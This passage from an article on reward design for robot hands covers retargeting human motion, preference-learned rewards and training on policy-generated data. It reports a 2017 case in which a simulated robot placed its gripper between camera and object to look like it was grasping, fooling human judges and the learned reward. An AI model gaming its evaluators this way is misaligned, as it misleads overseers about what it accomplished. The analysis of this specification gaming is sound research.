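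Rajeswaran and colleagues described the movements learned from shaped rewards as erratic and unlike human movement. Their examples include an odd finger position when picking up the ball, an unnatural grip on the hammer and unnatural use of the wrist when opening the door. They found the policies trained with demonstrations more human-like, but they judged this from video and acknowledged that the quality of a movement is hard to quantify.

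Rajeswaran and colleagues tested robustness by changing the ball's mass and size after training. The policy trained on a shaped reward performed poorly with unfamiliar balls, and the one trained with demonstrations did much better. They attribute the difference to the robustness of human strategies. However, the two policies also had different rewards, so the shaping terms could have caused some of the brittleness. They also added small random errors to the hand's commands while recording the demonstrations, which may have taught the second policy to recover from mistakes.

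### Following a recorded hand

Demonstrating a task through a robot is slow. Abuelsamen cites timings by Qiu and colleagues in which a person took 3.8 seconds to demonstrate a grasp with a bare hand and 19.7 seconds by remotely controlling a humanoid robot. Pouring took 4.8 and 37.3 seconds, respectively. *DexUMI* (2025) reports that collecting demonstrations with a wearable device was 3.2 times as efficient as remote control, though still slower than using a bare hand.

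A recording of a bare hand contains no robot commands, so developers convert the motion to fit the robot's fingers, a step called retargeting. They then reward a policy in simulation for following the converted motion. This approach, called motion tracking, replaces many shaping terms with a recorded example, and the simulator filters out movements that its physics does not allow.

Retargeting can lose the fingertips' contact with the object, which is the part of the motion that matters most. A common method copies the human joint angles as closely as possible, without considering the object. Suppose a robot finger is 10 centimetres long, with joints 10, 5.5 and 2.5 centimetres from its tip. If each joint is wrong by 5 degrees in the same direction, the fingertip moves by about 1.6 centimetres, which is more than the thickness of a pen. Each joint angle looks accurate, but the fingertip could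 be inside the pen it should be touching, or well clear of it.

Matching fingertip positions doesn't solve the problem either. *A Minimalist Retargeting-Guided Reinforcement Learning Recipe for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) shows that simple methods of this kind can leave the hand deep inside the object, which can make the simulation unstable if training starts from that pose. Pushing the fingers out afterwards can misplace them. *OATH* (2026) adds that fingertip positions don't show how hard to grip, and that each new motion usually needs its own training run.

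*TopoRetarget* (2026) tries to preserve both the shape of the hand and how it meets the object. According to Abuelsamen, it succeeded on 87.5 per cent of its own pen-spinning recordings, compared with 46.9 per cent for the best alternative.

Motion tracking still needs a written reward. PhysHOI's reward for simulated human figures multiplies separate scores for the body, the object, the spatial relation between them, and contact. If all four scores are 0.9, the product is 0.66. If the contact score falls to 0.1, the product drops to 0.07, whereas the average would still be 0.7. With multiplication, a perfect body pose can't offset missing contact. Abuelsamen reports 95.4 per cent success for PhysHOI and 27.0 per cent for an earlier tracking method.

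Some developers have had to add hand-written terms back. *Do as I Do* (2026) found that a tracking reward was too imprecise when the hand picked up or put down an object. A policy that leaves the object on the table may be only slightly off the recorded path at first, so it loses little reward. The developers added a fixed penalty for each moment when the hand should be touching the object but is not, or when the object should be resting on the floor but is not.

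Imitating a human more closely can make a robot perform worse. Abuelsamen describes a system by another Chen and colleagues that copies only the motion of the human wrist and lets reinforcement learning find the finger movements. Adding a reward for matching the human fingertips lowered its performance. A robot's fingers differ from a person's in length, shape and mobility, so the best movement for one may not suit the other. For example, OpenAI's block-turning policy made precise grips with the robot hand's unusually mobile little finger.

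The success criteria are also loose. ManipTrans counts a motion as successful even if the fingertips are up to 6 centimetres from their recorded positions, far enough to put a finger on the wrong side of a small cube. A policy can therefore pass without reproducing the contacts that made the human's handling secure.

### Learning a reward from preferences

A judge doesn't have to be able to perform the movement. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of short clips and asked which was closer to the goal. They trained a neural network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the clips that people preferred, and then trained a policy to maximise those scores. In the usual version of this method, if two clips have total scores R₁ and R₂, the model's predicted probability that a person will prefer the first is

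1/(1 + e^(−(R₁ − R₂)))

If two options have equal scores, each has a predicted 50 per cent chance of being chosen, and a lead of 2 points raises the higher-scoring option's chance to about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated one-legged robot that learned a backflip from about 900 such choices, which took less than an hour of a person's time. The researchers also spent two hours writing their own reward for a backflip. It worked, but they found the result much less elegant.

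Ding, Chen and colleagues applied the method to simulated Shadow Hands in *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference* (2023). They started with 20 tasks, mostly for two hands, and dropped three that the policies could not do well enough. They trained several policies for each task, then showed five people pairs of videos and asked which hand moved more like a human's, with "not sure" as an option. They collected 1,000 answers in each of four rounds, at 10 to 20 seconds per answer, so the whole set took 11 to 22 hours of viewing.

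The researchers added the reward model's score, multiplied by a weight, to the ordinary task reward. After each round, they trained the policies further with this combined reward and collected new comparisons. They then asked the same five people to compare the resulting policies with the originals, 500 times for each row below.

| Comparison | Preferred the new policy | Preferred the original | Not sure |
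|---|---|---|---|
| After one round, training tasks | 25.1% | 22.2% | 52.7% |
| After four rounds, training tasks | 35.7% | 13.4% | 50.9% |
| After four rounds, four new tasks | 24.9% | 13.0% | 62.1% |

The difference after one round could easily be due to chance. After four rounds, when the judges had a preference, they chose the new policy 73 per cent of the time on the training tasks and 66 per cent on the new ones. They still could not decide in at least half of the comparisons. Because the five judges had also provided the training data, the results show that the policies moved closer to their taste, which other people may not share.

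Despite this gain, the learned reward lowered average success on the training tasks from 55 to 47 per cent, though success on the new tasks barely changed, from 48 to 47 per cent. On four tasks, written penalties on torque and energy cut average success from 71 to 45 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for the learned reward. With the written penalties, the hands never opened a bottle cap. Those penalties may have been too strong, but the comparison suggests that preferences can discourage awkward movement without discouraging movement altogether.

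The reward model's input is the hands' joint positions and commands over eight frames, about a third of a second, with no information about the object. Ding and colleagues chose this input so that one model could work for every task. As a result, the same finger movements get the same score whether the cube is secure or slipping, and only the task reward differs between the two cases. A third of a second is also too short to show most of a finger gait, so the model is better suited to scoring posture and jerkiness than strategy.

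Excessive squeezing is also hard to see on video, so the judges may have missed it. The question also didn't cover whether a movement was secure or efficient, and a human-like movement could be neither.

The survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) found only a few robot-hand systems that use people's corrections during training.

### A grasp that only looked right

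People's preferences can differ from a task score in useful ways. In one *EUREKA* experiment, a person commented on a simulated humanoid's running, and a language model used the comments to revise the reward. Ma and colleagues then showed 20 people videos of the resulting runner and of one trained with the best reward from the automatic search. A large majority preferred the runner trained with the comments, although it was slightly slower. Its gait looked safer and more stable, which the automatic score did not measure. The experiment did not involve a hand, so it shows only that people may accept a lower score for better-looking movement.

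A policy can also earn approval without doing the task. In the 2017 preference experiments, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The people judging it saw the scene from a single viewpoint, as Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Finds A Way*.

If the object is a metre from the camera and the gripper is 10 centimetres closer to the camera than the object is, the gripper looks only about 11 per cent larger than it would at the object. A viewer who does not know the gripper's exact size could easily miss the difference.

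People were more likely to choose a clip when the gripper happened to line up with the object on screen, so the reward model learned to score such positions highly. The false grasp exploited this learned reward, rather than a written one, and did not require the policy to understand the camera or intend to deceive anyone. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, use the case to show that human feedback can itself make a learned reward inaccurate.

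OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. The account doesn't include the number of training runs that produced the false grasp. The task also involved grasping with a simple gripper rather than turning an object within a hand.

In-hand manipulation makes mistakes even harder to see, because the fingers normally cover much of the object, as they did when Handa and colleagues' policy caged the cube. Extra camera angles would help, but no camera shows how hard a finger presses. Approval is therefore also a proxy. It captures qualities that people can see but cannot easily write down, but it misses whatever the video doesn't show.

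### Rewards that produce the training data

Human demonstrations have become the main way to train dexterous hands in recent research. In a survey, Abuelsamen counted 13 papers from 2023 that trained in simulation and 4 that trained on human demonstrations. In 2024, 18 papers used demonstrations and 15 used simulation. Demonstrations accounted for 22 of 34 papers in 2025 and 8 of 13 in the part of 2026 that the survey covers.

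These counts do not show that demonstrations work better for turning objects in the hand, because newer papers have largely moved from cube rotation to tool use and two-handed work, which people can demonstrate more easily. Pei concludes that the match between human and robot matters more than the volume of recordings, citing a result in which 10,000 hours of glove data were more useful than 2 million hours of web video.

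Many policies that appear to have learned by imitation still depend on written rewards, because the recordings they copy often come from policies trained in simulation on a reward. Abuelsamen argues that a flaw in the reward can still reach the final robot this way.

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DexterityGen*, built a controller to help people operate an Allegro Hand remotely. They first trained policies in simulation to move objects from one grasp to another. The researchers rewarded closeness to the target grasp and reaching it, and penalized work, torque and large actions. They varied the weights on these penalties, and on a penalty for fingertip speed, to produce both fast and slow styles of movement. They then recorded 10 billion steps, equivalent to almost 32 years of robot time.

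The final controller has no reward. It learned to generate finger movements like the recorded ones, and it adjusts them towards the operator's command. The probability of a movement x is proportional to

p(x given the hand's recent state) × e^(−distance between x and the command)

The first factor favours movements that were common in the data, and the second favours movements close to what the operator asked for.

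Two people tried to turn large and small objects with the palm facing up or down. Without the controller, they failed all 20 attempts at each of the four combinations. With it, they succeeded in 12, 13, 10 and 9 of 20 attempts.

The controller could also override the operator. When the operator moved a supporting finger by mistake, the controller kept the finger in contact, and it could keep holding an object even when the operator tried to open the hand. Under the formula, if the data make holding on 99 times as likely as letting go in a given state, and the command favours letting go by a factor of 20, the hand is still about five times as likely to hold on as to let go.

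Yin and colleagues intended the controller to prevent drops, and they switched it off when they wanted to release an object. Still, the example supports Abuelsamen's argument, because the reward function gave credit for moving from grasp to grasp but never for letting go, and the controller kept this bias even though it had no reward of its own.

Less desirable habits could survive in the same way. Before training the controller, the researchers removed the last two seconds of any recording that ended in a drop. This filter would keep recordings of a policy that squeezed too hard, hovered near its target or depended on unrealistic friction, as long as it kept hold of the object. The researchers report none of these faults, but neither the reward nor the filter measured contact quality directly.

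Repairing such a fault by changing a reward weight would also mean retraining the original policies, using about 300 GPU-hours to make new recordings, and then training the controller on 96 GPUs for another three days. *DexFLEX* (2026), a later controller with a similar aim, predicts the contact each proposed movement would produce before choosing one, which could help it reject some bad movements when the hand is in use.

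Training through data gives developers an extra chance to remove bad behaviour. For example, Wang and colleagues kept only the pen spins that succeeded on a real hand. This excludes motions that work only in simulation, but it would keep a motion that spins the pen with far more force than necessary.
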